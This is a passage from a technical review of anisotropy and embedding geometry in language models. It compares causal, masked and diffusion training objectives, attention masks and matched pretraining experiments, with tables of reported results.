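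Comparing words within sentences is more informative for the lower layers. Words from the same sentence had more similar representations than random words did in BERT, but not in GPT-2. The attention mask could explain this difference as well as the loss could, since each word's representation draws on the whole sentence in BERT but only on the preceding words in GPT-2.

### Causal models without the narrow cone

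In *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*, Su and Collier checked whether GPT-2 is typical. They ran 38 causal models, with 117 million to 30 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text in 16 languages. Their isotropy score is one minus the average cosine similarity between the representations of tokens in the same text.

GPT-2 small and medium scored at most 0.25, which means an average cosine of at least 0.75. All the other models scored much higher, including the two larger GPT-2 models, three GPT-Neo models and the OPT family. In the multilingual comparison, every model scored above 0.5. Size alone can't explain the two low scores, because the smallest GPT-Neo has 125 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small. Su and Collier mention training data, initialization and optimization as possible causes but didn't test them.

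Their threshold for calling a model isotropic is lenient, though. A score of 0.5 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.5. At that value, the offset shared by all the vectors is as long as a vector's typical distance from the mean. CLIP's vectors for COCO captions have almost the same average cosine, 0.51, and Liang and colleagues describe these vectors as a cone. However, tokens from one text share a topic, which tends to raise their cosines, so the same models would probably look somewhat more isotropic if the tokens came from different texts.

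Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large Pythia models are isotropic. They followed the models through training and traced the isotropy to the final layer normalization. They also report that anisotropic models don't develop as earlier theories predicted. According to Kulkarni and colleagues, Machina and Mercer measured the last layer's vector for the final token.

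A toy example shows how one normalization step could do this. Suppose every normalized hidden state has the value 3 in one coordinate, and the other coordinates hold centred noise with a total variance of 1. The average cosine is then $9/(9+1) = 0.9$. If the learned scale shrinks the constant coordinate tenfold, the average cosine falls to $0.09/(0.09+1) \approx 0.08$. Pythia has untied weights, so its output vectors can grow tenfold in that coordinate to compensate, which leaves the next-token loss unchanged.

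Measurements from before the last layer support this account. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compares the last hidden states of different prompts in every layer but the final one. The average cosine was around 0.8 in a Pythia model but only around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, with little change across layers. Pythia can therefore be strongly anisotropic before the final layer and still produce isotropic vectors there, while other causal models have a low average cosine throughout.

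These exceptions show that causal language modelling does not always produce a narrow cone, but the objective could still make one more likely.

### The same average cosine with different shapes

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports high anisotropy in the OPT models, which Su and Collier describe as isotropic. The survey covers 21 causal models from five families and averages the cosine similarity over 5,000 random pairs of hidden states, using parallel sentences in ten languages. Halfway through the network, the average was above 0.85 in every model and reached 0.99 in OPT.

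Su and Collier probably measured the last layer, which would make the two results compatible. Holmström and colleagues found that the average cosine drops sharply over the last two layers in most of the families, so a model can be "isotropic" at its output and extremely anisotropic in the middle.

At the layer where the languages overlapped most, they also subtracted the mean and counted the principal directions needed to cover 98% of the variance.

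| Model | Average cosine | Directions for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B were both trained on next-token prediction. Both have 4,096-dimensional hidden states, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. After the mean is subtracted, however, OPT's vectors spread over most of the available directions, while Qwen3's spread over very few.

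A few unusual tokens might account for much of Qwen3's figure. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) reports rare tokens in the older Qwen2.5 whose hidden states are often more than 1,000 units long. Suppose one token in 1,000 has length 1,000 and always points the same way, while the rest have length 10 and are centred on the origin. That single direction then carries about 91% of the variance, although it captures almost nothing about the other 999 tokens.

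The low count also doesn't mean that Qwen3's vectors contain little information. In its middle layers, the top directions hold 98% of the variance, but a linear classifier using them could hardly do better than chance at identifying a word's language. Using the remaining 2%, it was right at least 99% of the time.

Size also has no consistent effect. The larger BLOOM model is more anisotropic than the smaller one on both measures, whereas the larger GPT-2 models are less anisotropic than the smaller ones. The two surveys probably used different layers, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do rule out a simple correction for size.

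### Encoders against decoders

Researchers often call bidirectional models such as BERT *encoders* and causal models such as GPT-2 *decoders*. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds on English Wikipedia text. The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and the decoders included GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon, Llama 2 and OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters. At each layer, the vectors were centred and the share of variance along their first principal component was computed.

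In the decoders this share was highest in the middle layers and lower at both ends, while in the encoders it stayed fairly level. This is compatible with Ethayarajh's finding that GPT-2's average cosine is highest in the last layer, because centring removes the common offset. The offset can be largest in the last layer even if the centred representations are most stretched in the middle layers.

This is one of the clearest contrasts between encoders and decoders, but it may not come from the loss. The encoders are all much smaller than the largest decoders, and they use a different attention mask. ALBERT also reuses one set of weights in every layer, which could make its profile flatter. And if a few hidden states with very large norms dominate the variance in the middle of a decoder, as they might in Qwen3, the peak may have little to do with ordinary tokens.

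The geometry also changes a lot during training, while the objective stays the same. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that anisotropy grew and then levelled off across checkpoints of BLOOM-3B and Pythia-2.8B. In six causal models, they found that intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply early in training and later declined.

Two of these models, BLOOM-1.1B and TinyLlama-1.1B, have the same number of parameters, but TinyLlama had a higher intrinsic dimension both at its peak and at the end. TinyLlama was trained on 3 trillion tokens and BLOOM on 341 billion. TinyLlama also has wider hidden states, untied weights and a different activation function, so any of these differences could be responsible.

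Encoders aren't always more isotropic than decoders. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports the average cosine similarity at each model's most isotropic layer for three models of program code. It was 0.74 in CodeLlama and 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder, both decoders, and 0.94 in StarEncoder, an encoder trained with masked prediction.

### How embeddings move during training

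Bernas and colleagues looked for a difference in how the two kinds of model train. They correlated each token's log frequency with how far its embedding strays from its average position, excluding the early phase of training, when embeddings have not yet stabilized.

The correlation between frequency and distance is about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, so frequency accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in distance. In the two masked EuroBERT models, it accounts for only about 4% and 1%. Bernas and colleagues still see EuroBERT as a weak case of the same effect, because the smallest and largest distances in its 610-million-parameter version change slightly with frequency in the expected direction.

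They suggest that EuroBERT's masking rate of 50% may be one reason for the weaker correlation. But hiding half the occurrences of each token can't by itself weaken the correlation, because halving every count shifts all the log frequencies by the same amount, which leaves a linear correlation unchanged. If masking is responsible, it must change what the updates do and not just how many there are. EuroBERT's balanced multilingual data are an equally good explanation.

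The measurements cover how input embeddings move, not how hidden states spread out. Bernas and colleagues connect the two with a geometric argument, which assumes that embeddings lie near a curved surface, at least locally. The effect of the curvature on the observed directions shrinks with the square of a token's distance from its centre, so a token confined to a tenth of the distance shows a hundredth of the effect. Frequent tokens should therefore appear to lie on a flat, low-dimensional surface.

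In their main experiment, they estimated a few dominant directions from the activations during training, then measured how much of the actual gradient lay along them. In both encoders and decoders, these directions captured more of the gradient, and more of its anisotropy, than control subspaces of the same dimension. Part of the mechanism may therefore be the same under masked and next-token prediction.

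### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models, which restore missing tokens from context on both sides as masked models do, offer a different comparison, because some of them are as large as modern causal models. Goel and colleagues studied three models:

- LLaDA-8B, trained from scratch as a diffusion model
- Qwen2.5-7B, a causal model
- Dream-7B, which started from Qwen2.5's weights and then went through diffusion training

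The cosine between a token's hidden states at consecutive layers, $\cos(h^{(i)}, h^{(i+1)})$, measures change across depth rather than isotropy, because it never compares two different tokens. In LLaDA this cosine stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13 and was lowest in the last eight layers. Qwen2.5 had no similar plateau. Dream-7B's pattern was close to Qwen2.5's, even though Dream-7B's later training used a diffusion objective.

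A layer can change a hidden state substantially even when the cosine between its input and output is 0.95. If the layer adds a vector perpendicular to the hidden state, that vector can be about a third as long as the hidden state. A common offset can mask an even greater change in the rest of the vector. If the offset makes up 95% of the vector's squared length, a layer could replace all the remaining content with something unrelated and the cosine would still be 0.95.

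Goel and colleagues therefore tested whether the models need these layers. They skipped the layers with the highest cosines, but never two adjacent layers, and ran the models on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming tasks. The table gives the share of its original score that each model kept, averaged over the four sets.

| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-base |
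|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| 4 | 93% | 43% | 29% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 5% | 4% | 17% |

Skipping six of LLaDA's 32 layers saved 18.75% of the computation and lowered its score only slightly, while skipping four of Qwen2.5's 28 layers cut its score by more than half. Goel and colleagues conclude from the base version of Dream-7B that diffusion training made the model somewhat more tolerant of skipping than Qwen2.5, but the Qwen2.5 model in their comparison was instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned version of Dream did worse than Qwen2.5 with four layers skipped and about the same with six.

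The early plateau probably doesn't fully explain LLaDA's tolerance for skipped layers. LLaDA kept 77% of its score on the easier mathematics problems with six layers skipped at random, while Qwen2.5 kept 6% with six carefully chosen layers skipped. LLaDA's early layers also contribute to its performance. When Goel and colleagues allowed consecutive layers among the eight they skipped, LLaDA kept 40% of its score on those problems, down from 94%.

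They also compared neighbouring tokens, which comes closer to measuring isotropy. In LLaDA's first 16 layers, the cosine similarity between adjacent tokens' hidden states was consistently above 0.9. In Qwen2.5 and Dream-7B, it was lower and varied more from token to token. During generation, the positions a diffusion model has yet to fill all hold the same placeholder, which could raise the similarity. But Dream-7B generates text in a similar way without showing the pattern, so the placeholder alone can't explain it.

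Dream-7B is the most informative of the three models. Its similarity to Qwen2.5 shows that the geometry left by an earlier objective can persist after training on a new one. This makes sense if many geometries give equally good predictions, because further training would then do little to change the one the model started with. The evidence that diffusion training itself produces LLaDA's pattern is weaker, because LLaDA was the only large diffusion model in the comparison trained from scratch.

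### Relations between words

The surveys described so far concern how vectors are arranged, regardless of meaning. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether the relation between two nouns can be identified from hidden states, in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They compared ModernBERT (masked), LLaDA (diffusion) and LLaMA-3.1-8B (causal), using fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector, as a baseline.

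The relations include "kind of" (a robin is a kind of bird), "part of", synonymy and antonymy. For two words with vectors $e_w$ and $e_v$, a probe computes a score

$$z_r = e_w^\top W_r\, e_v$$

for each relation $r$, where $W_r$ is a learned matrix, and chooses the relation with the highest score. No word in the test pairs occurred in the training pairs. Cao and colleagues also trained probes on random vectors and subtracted their scores, so zero means no better than random vectors.

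| Test | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relation | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Getting its direction right | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Indirect "kind of" relations | −0.11 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.13 |

The causal model, LLaMA, did best on all three tests, but no model did well. LLaMA's lead came from relations with a direction, such as "kind of" and "part of". ModernBERT was slightly better on synonyms, and the fixed fastText vectors narrowly beat LLaMA on antonyms.

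This isn't good evidence that next-token prediction encodes relations better. LLaMA has about 20 times as many parameters as ModernBERT and was trained on more text than LLaDA. The main results also come from the last layer, where the losses of ModernBERT and LLaDA, like BERT's, barely constrain the hidden states of visible words.

Cao and colleagues then removed either the word itself or its context and retrained the probes. For direct "kind of" relations, from the narrower word to the broader one, removing the word lowered LLaMA's score by 0.17 and removing the context lowered it by 0.06. The context mattered more in the other two models. Removing it lowered ModernBERT's score by 0.15 and LLaDA's by 0.17, while removing the word lowered them by 0.11 and 0.12. The researchers suggest that the training objectives explain the difference.

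The attention mask may explain LLaMA's larger loss just as well as the objective does. To remove the word from ModernBERT or LLaDA, Cao and colleagues replaced it with a placeholder, which can still draw on both sides of the sentence. For LLaMA they used the hidden state of the preceding token, which reflects only the words up to that point. A model with a causal mask should therefore lose more under this test, whatever its objective.

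### The embedding tables of recent models

Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, examined the input embeddings of six recent causal models, not their hidden states. Shravan measured the length of the mean vector, which was about 60 times larger in GPT-OSS-120B than in Llama-3.2-1B, and on this basis describes GPT-OSS as far more anisotropic than the other models.

| Model | Average cosine | Length of the mean vector |
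|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

By average cosine, GPT-OSS is close to isotropic, and SmolLM2 is the most anisotropic of the six models. A long mean vector indicates a narrow cone only if it is long compared with the embeddings themselves, and the mean vector in GPT-OSS is long mainly because its embeddings are. If the embeddings within each model have similar lengths, the offset formula implies a typical length of about $22/\sqrt{0.05} \approx 98$ in GPT-OSS, compared with about 1 in Gemma.

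The neighbourhoods were more alike across models than the offsets were. In all six models, the nearest neighbours of a word such as "run" were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark. This fits Wang's bound for output vectors, which constrains neighbours but not offsets. Some of these models use the same table for input and output, so the bound may also apply to their input vectors.

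### Why released models can't isolate the objective

Among causal models alone, average cosine similarity ranges from about 0.2 in the Llama and Mistral models to 0.99 in OPT and Qwen3. StarEncoder, a masked model, falls within that range at 0.94. These figures come from different texts, tokens and layers, so they aren't exactly comparable, but the objective clearly isn't the only major influence. Representations are also unevenly spread in transformers for speech and images.

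Statistical controls can't separate the influences with so few independent cases. The 21 models in Holmström and colleagues' survey come from five families, and models in one family share most of their data, code and training settings, so the survey is closer to five independent tests than to 21. All five families use next-token prediction. In the comparisons between objectives, LLaDA is the only diffusion model trained from scratch, and EuroBERT is the only masked family whose embeddings Bernas and colleagues followed. The effect of anything else peculiar to one of these training recipes can't be distinguished from the effect of its objective.

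Surveying more released models, even hundreds, would help only up to a point, because models trained with different objectives also differ systematically in other ways. Developers choose the attention mask, masking rate, learning rate and amount of data to suit the objective, and they have mostly built masked models at much smaller sizes than causal ones.

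## Controlled experiments: causal against masked prediction

Several groups have trained matched models to isolate the effect of the objective. Their experiments show that the objective changes what hidden states encode, and that part of this change remains after later training on a different objective. They provide much less evidence about how the objective affects the spread of hidden states. Most of the experiments also change the attention mask along with the loss.

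### One transformer, three tasks

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer separately on next-token prediction, masked prediction and translation. The three models had the same initial weights and learned from the same sentences. For translation, the researchers examined only the encoder, which processes the source sentence with bidirectional attention.

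They wanted to know how much a hidden state at each layer reveals about the token at its position. Mutual information measures this, but counting exact vectors wouldn't work. Almost every hidden state is unique, so each one would identify its token perfectly. At each layer they therefore took 5 million hidden states of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and used k-means to sort them into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors. With $t$ for the token and $c$ for the cluster, the estimate is

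$$I = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c) \log \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}.$$

Suppose the only tokens are "is" and "was", and both are equally common. If every cluster contains just one of them, the cluster determines the token, and the mutual information is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If every cluster is a 90:10 mixture, it falls to 0.37, and if every cluster is half and half, it is 0. The estimate therefore depends on geometry, since it falls when the hidden states of different words mix. But adding the same offset to every hidden state doesn't affect it, because the same vectors stay close together.

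Under CLM, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token rose. This makes sense because the hidden state at "apple" has to predict "pie", and the identity of "apple" matters only as far as it helps with that. The translation encoder lost much less information about the current token. Under MLM, the hidden states first lost information about their own token and then regained it in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

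It is surprising that token identity returns in the top layers of the MLM model on ordinary text with no gaps, because plain MLM doesn't reward anything at visible words. The likely explanation is that the model was trained with BERT's recipe, which selects 15% of the tokens as targets, replaces 80% of these with a placeholder and 10% with a random word, and leaves 10% unchanged. Half of the visible words that the model has to predict are therefore wrong, so it has to check them against their context. If no targets were left visible, token identity might not return in the top layers. This could be tested on the MLM models of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, which were trained with a placeholder in place of every target.

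Voita and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a second method. They took occurrences of 100 words, added occurrences of ten easily confused words for each, and checked how many of the nearest hidden states belonged to the same word. The curves closely resembled those for mutual information. In plots of the hidden states, "is", "are", "was" and "were" became more mixed in the higher layers of the CLM and translation models but separated in those of the MLM model.

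### Larger differences than between random seeds

The researchers also compared whole layers across models using a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of coordinates in two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly. Two sets count as identical if one is a linear transformation of the other. The comparison is therefore unaffected by the linear stretch that the prediction losses do not determine, or by any offset shared by all the vectors in a set.

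Models trained with different objectives differed much more than models trained with the same objective from different initial weights, so the objective does more than stretch the hidden states. The translation and MLM models were closer to each other than either was to the CLM model. Voita and colleagues suggest this may be because both can use context from the whole sentence and both have to preserve the current token, either to translate it or to restore it.

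The comparison between translation and MLM is especially useful because both use a bidirectional mask, so the mask can't explain why these two models differ more than models that differ only in random seed. But the translation encoder also feeds a separate decoder, and the MLM model trained on partly corrupted text for a million steps, while the others trained until they converged.

Another experiment shows that corrupting the input can matter by itself. In the CLM and translation models, rare tokens had an extreme influence on the hidden states of other tokens, in every layer of the CLM model and in the first layer of the translation model. The MLM model's lower layers showed no such effect. Retraining the CLM and translation models with 10% of the input tokens replaced at random removed it. The apparent effect of masked prediction was therefore due at least partly to noise in the input,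 which developers can add when training with any objective.

### Predicting first letters and random labels

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn…?*, kept BERT's architecture and bidirectional mask and changed the prediction target. Besides ordinary MLM, they tried four other targets:

- **Altered words:** the model has to spot words that the researchers have shuffled or replaced.
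- **First character:** it predicts only the first character of a hidden token, from 29 classes.
- **Character codes:** it adds up the numerical codes of the hidden token's characters and predicts the remainder after division by 5. For "pie" the sum is 112 + 105 + 101 = 318, so the label is 3. "Cherry" also has label 3, while "cake" has label 4.
- **Random labels:** each hidden token gets one of five labels at random.

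The table gives the average GLUE scores of the largest and smallest models after fine-tuning, and the accuracy of probes on the largest model. The probes predict the tense of the main verb, the top-level structure of the sentence, and whether two neighbouring words have changed places.

| Target | GLUE, 12 layers | GLUE, 4 layers | Tense | Structure | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden word (MLM) | 79.8 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 76.9 | 86.5 |
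| Altered words | 79.8 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| First character | 76.7 | 72.6 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| Character codes | 75.2 | 70.4 | 88.7 | 81.4 | 82.7 |
| Random labels | 56.4 | 68.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 | 68.9 |

Predicting character codes costs surprisingly little, although the labels mean nothing to a human reader. The model even does slightly better than MLM at tense and clearly better at sentence structure. (The paper's text credits MLM with the 83.6 for structure, but its table of results gives that score to the altered-words model.)

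The character-code target works because the label depends entirely on the hidden word. If "pie" has probability 0.5 after "the best apple" and "cake" has 0.3, the model should favour label 3 over label 4, which requires learning which words fit the gap. Each label carries less information than the word itself, at most $\log 5 \approx 1.6$ nats, but the model gets billions of labels. A random label has no connection with the text, so the best possible prediction is always 20% for each class.

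Meaningless targets do produce worse representations in some cases. One probe tests whether a noun or verb has been replaced with another, which requires information about which words fit. The model trained with MLM scored 61.7% and the one trained to predict character codes scored 54.0%, where guessing gives about 50%.

Alajrami and Aletras conclude that data and model size may matter more than the objective, but their own results suggest that size and objective matter about equally. Cutting the model from twelve layers to four lowers MLM's GLUE score by 5.1 points, and replacing MLM with character codes lowers the larger model's score by 4.6. Replacing MLM with random labels lowers it far more, by 23.4 points. The GLUE scores also can't show whether the models learned anything from random labels, because the comparison doesn't include an untrained model fine-tuned in the same way.

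The probes were small neural networks, which can undo an offset or a stretch in the representations. Models with similar probing scores could therefore have very different average cosine similarities.

### Matched models at larger scale

Two studies from 2025 trained matched CLM and MLM models on far more text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained each of their main models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve datasets with six learning rates and five random seeds, for a total of over 15,000 runs. The table shows average scores for models with 610 million parameters and a masking rate of 40%. For the model in the last column, the first quarter of training used CLM and the rest used MLM.

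| Task | CLM | MLM | CLM, then MLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 83.6 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Finding names in text | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Question answering | 42.1 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Retrieval | 76.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |

MLM's largest lead over CLM is in question answering, but one of the three datasets, ReCoRD, inflates the average gap. The CLM model scored 0.4 on ReCoRD and the MLM model 39.9. On SQuAD, a more standard test, the CLM model scored 69.4 and the MLM model 77.8. CLM did slightly better at finding names, perhaps because this task depends less on the wider context. The CLM models were also less sensitive to the learning rate during fine-tuning.

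All the models used a bidirectional mask during fine-tuning. The CLM models had been pretrained only with a causal mask and had at most 1,000 steps to adapt, so some of their deficit may reflect the change of mask rather than poorer representations.

The advantage of combining the objectives is also less certain than the table suggests. With a masking rate of 20%, pure MLM scored 65.0 on question answering, which cuts the two-stage model's lead from 5.0 points to 2.8. The reported error margins come from repeating only the fine-tuning, so they don't include variation between pretraining runs.

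### Why CLM learns faster at first

Early in training, CLM was ahead on every kind of task. After 2,000 steps, for instance, the CLM model scored 47.8 in retrieval and the MLM model 30.6. One obvious reason is that MLM with 40% masking makes only 40% as many predictions. After 5,000 steps, an MLM model has made about as many predictions as a CLM model after 2,000. The published checkpoints allow a comparison at exactly these points:

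| Task | CLM, 2,000 steps | MLM, 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Finding names in text | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| Question answering | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| Retrieval | 47.8 | 54.5 |

When the two models have made equal numbers of predictions, CLM's lead nearly disappears, and MLM leads in retrieval. At 10,000 steps, the MLM model beats the CLM model at 5,000 steps on all four kinds of task, despite having made a fifth fewer predictions. Matching the number of predictions is an imperfect comparison, because the MLM model has then read two and a half times as much text and is further along in its learning-rate schedule. Still, the results suggest that CLM learns faster early on mostly because it makes more predictions per text.

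### Six pairs of encoders and decoders

In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained the Ettin models, pairs of encoders and decoders that differ only in the loss and the attention mask. There are five pairs according to the paper's text but six in its tables, ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Most of the models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the 1B models on a third of that. Two trillion is twenty times the number of tokens used in the other study.

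The researchers then trained every decoder on masked prediction and every encoder on next-token prediction, to see whether a model can switch roles. This second stage lasted 50 billion tokens for most model sizes and a third of that for the 1B models. Following LLM2Vec (2024), they converted the decoders with *masked next-token prediction*, in which the model fills each gap from the hidden state one position earlier. In "My ___ makes the best ___ pie", it predicts "grandma" from the hidden state at "My" and "apple" from the one at "best". The model can thus keep predicting the following token while it learns to use the words on both sides.

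The table shows results for the two largest sizes. In MNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last column is an average over ten tasks usually given to decoders, such as completing a passage or answering trivia questions.

| Model | MNLI | Retrieval | Decoder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400M encoder | 91.3 | 42.24 | 48.2 |
| 400M decoder | 88.2 | 39.93 | 53.1 |
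| 400M decoder, converted | 87.6 | 41.44 | 48.4 |
| 1B encoder | 91.8 | 43.35 | 50.7 |
| 1B decoder | 89.9 | 41.70 | 59.0 |
| 1B decoder, converted | 89.0 | 43.24 | 52.5 |

On MNLI, conversion didn't help at either size, and the 400M encoder beat the converted 1B decoder by 2.3 points. In retrieval, conversion closed about two thirds of the gap at 400M and nearly all of it at 1B. Weller and colleagues conclude that continued training on the reverse objective doesn't make up for starting with the wrong one. Their results support this for MNLI but only weakly for retrieval.

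The encoders converted into decoders also kept some of their original advantage. At all six sizes, the converted encoder scored lower on MNLI than the original encoder but higher than the ordinary decoder. At 400M, the converted encoder scored 89.4 and the decoder 88.2. Both finish training with the same loss and the same causal mask, so the difference must come from earlier training or from the extra text. Extra text alone probably doesn't explain it, because the decoders converted into encoders also got more text and gained little or nothing on MNLI.

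### Why the two studies disagree about conversion

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They trained finished CLM and MLM models, each with 610 million parameters, on MLM for another 22,000 steps (about 52 billion tokens). The converted CLM model then scored slightly higher in sentence classification (88.4 against 87.5), named-entity recognition and retrieval, and lower only in question answering (66.6 against 67.7).

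Weller and colleagues suspect that this result is an artefact of the small amount of pretraining. They argue that CLM still benefits from making more predictions per text at 100 billion tokens, and that this advantage should fade with more data. The comparison at equal numbers of predictions supports the first of these claims.

Another likely reason is the length of the conversion relative to pretraining. Both studies used about 50 billion tokens, but this was half as much as the original training for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues and only 2.5% for Ettin. The results are more alike at similar proportions. After 2,000 steps of conversion, about 5% of the original training, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' CLM model was still 4.7 points behind the MLM model on MNLI, down from 7.1, and 1.9 points behind in retrieval, down from about 3.4. As in Ettin, it was catching up faster in retrieval.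 It overtook the MLM model on MNLI only with much more training.

The conversion methods also differed. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used ordinary MLM and hid 40% of the tokens, while Weller and colleagues hid 15%. The models therefore made about 21 billion predictions during conversion in the first study and 7.5 billion in the second.

No one has tested these explanations directly. One could convert Ettin decoders from different stages of pretraining, using the same method each time, since Weller and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 8.5 billion tokens. If longer pretraining makes a decoder harder to convert, only the early checkpoints should catch up with the encoders. Dream-7B still resembles the causal model it started from, even after diffusion training, which suggests that a heavily trained model can be hard to change.

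### What task scores can hide

Neither of the two 2025 studies reports average cosine, effective rank or any other measure of spread. Their task scores are a poor substitute because fine-tuning changes the geometry. For example, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned their retrieval models with InfoNCE, which reduces a common offset, so two models could start with very different average cosines and finish with the same retrieval score. Both groups released their models, so the spread before fine-tuning could be measured without new training.

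*MoganBert-TR* (2026), which introduces a Turkish encoder, compared a model trained only on MLM with one trained first on CLM and then on MLM, using the hidden states exactly as pretraining left them. Linear probes found little difference between the two. Their part-of-speech scores were only 0.2 points apart, and their accuracy in classifying news by topic was identical. But the model that began with CLM did clearly better on every task that used cosine similarity directly.

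The developers attribute this to a dominant direction shared by all the vectors, which distorts cosines but need not affect a probe. If they are right, an early CLM phase left the final model with a smaller common component, the opposite of what GPT-2's reputation would suggest. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models in one language, and if the early phase used a causal mask, as CLM normally does, it changed more than the loss.

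*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) also finds traces of an earlier objective. A phase of CLM changed an encoder's lower layers in ways that later MLM training didn't undo. The paper compares hidden states with CKA, a measure of whether two models place the same texts in similar positions relative to each other. CKA ignores any offset shared by all the vectors, so this result concerns their arrangement around the mean.

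### Separating the loss from the attention mask

Three combinations of loss and attention mask would be enough to separate the effect of the training task from that of the mask. Comparing CLM with masked prediction, both under a causal mask, would isolate the effect of the task, including masked prediction's corrupted input. Comparing masked prediction under causal and bidirectional masks would isolate the effect of the mask. The fourth combination, CLM with a bidirectional mask, doesn't work.

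According to *Dual-Objective Language Models* (Samuel and Charpentier, 2025), Xue and colleagues (2025) trained masked diffusion models with a causal attention mask, which makes the comparison with ordinary causal models fairer. Xue and colleagues concluded that masked diffusion alone is a suboptimal objective for language. This suggests that the training task affects performance even when the attention mask is the same, but it doesn't show how the task affects the geometry of the representations.

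Other experiments keep the mask fixed and change the target. Alajrami and Aletras used a bidirectional mask. Zhang and colleagues, whose theory links masked prediction to more tightly connected data, used a causal mask and trained a model to predict one of the next two tokens. Both groups found differences in task scores, so not every difference between objectives comes from the mask. Neither group measured spread.

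### Both objectives in one model

Samuel and Charpentier took another approach and trained a single set of weights on both objectives at once. Their loss is

$$\alpha L_{\text{CLM}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{diffusion}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance. For the diffusion part, they draw a masking rate $r$ between 0 and 1 for each text, hide each token with probability $r$, and divide the loss by $r$. Texts with few gaps thus count as much on average as texts with many. The model uses a causal mask for CLM and a bidirectional one for diffusion. In both modes it predicts each token from the hidden state one position earlier, so the architecture doesn't have to change.

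They trained 50 models with 470 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each, varying $\alpha$ and how often the text repeated. They recommend $\alpha \approx 63/64$ for text that repeats at most 16 times. They tested the models on nine tasks under a causal mask, using a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Without repetition, a model with this $\alpha$ scored 26.9, compared with 26.1 for pure CLM. With 128 repetitions, the pure CLM model overfitted and scored 9.4, while the best mixture, with $\alpha = 1/8$, scored 19.1.

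With a bidirectional mask, pure CLM models did poorly, but a very small share of diffusion training was enough to fix this. Models with $\alpha$ between 15/16 and 255/256 all did about equally well, and much better than models trained on diffusion alone. At 255/256, only about 125 million of the 32 billion tokens were used for diffusion training.

In Ettin, by contrast, 50 billion tokens of masked prediction after CLM training weren't enough on MNLI. Learning both tasks from the start may be much easier than switching later, although the two studies tested different abilities. Samuel and Charpentier scored their models by the probabilities they gave to possible answers, without fine-tuning.

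Most of the mixed models also performed over one point better with a bidirectional mask on the question and a causal mask on the answer than with a causal mask on both. They had not been trained with this combination.

Samuel and Charpentier report no measures of geometry, but their released models could be used to study the mask and the training mix separately. Running one model on the same text with each mask would show how much the mask alone changes average cosine and effective rank. Running models with different values of $\alpha$ under the same mask would show how much the geometry depends on the balance of objectives during training. This second comparison would not completely isolate the effect of the loss, because a larger share of diffusion also means more training with the bidirectional mask.

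## Controlled experiments: contrastive and latent-space losses on text

The CLM and MLM losses depend on the last hidden states only through their dot products with the output vectors. Several groups have kept the text and architecture the same while replacing these losses or adding one that compares representations with each other. Losses that push representations apart reduce the common offset, but mainly in the layer where they are applied. Losses that only train the model to predict one representation from another can instead move all representations to nearly the same point.

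### Language models without an output vocabulary

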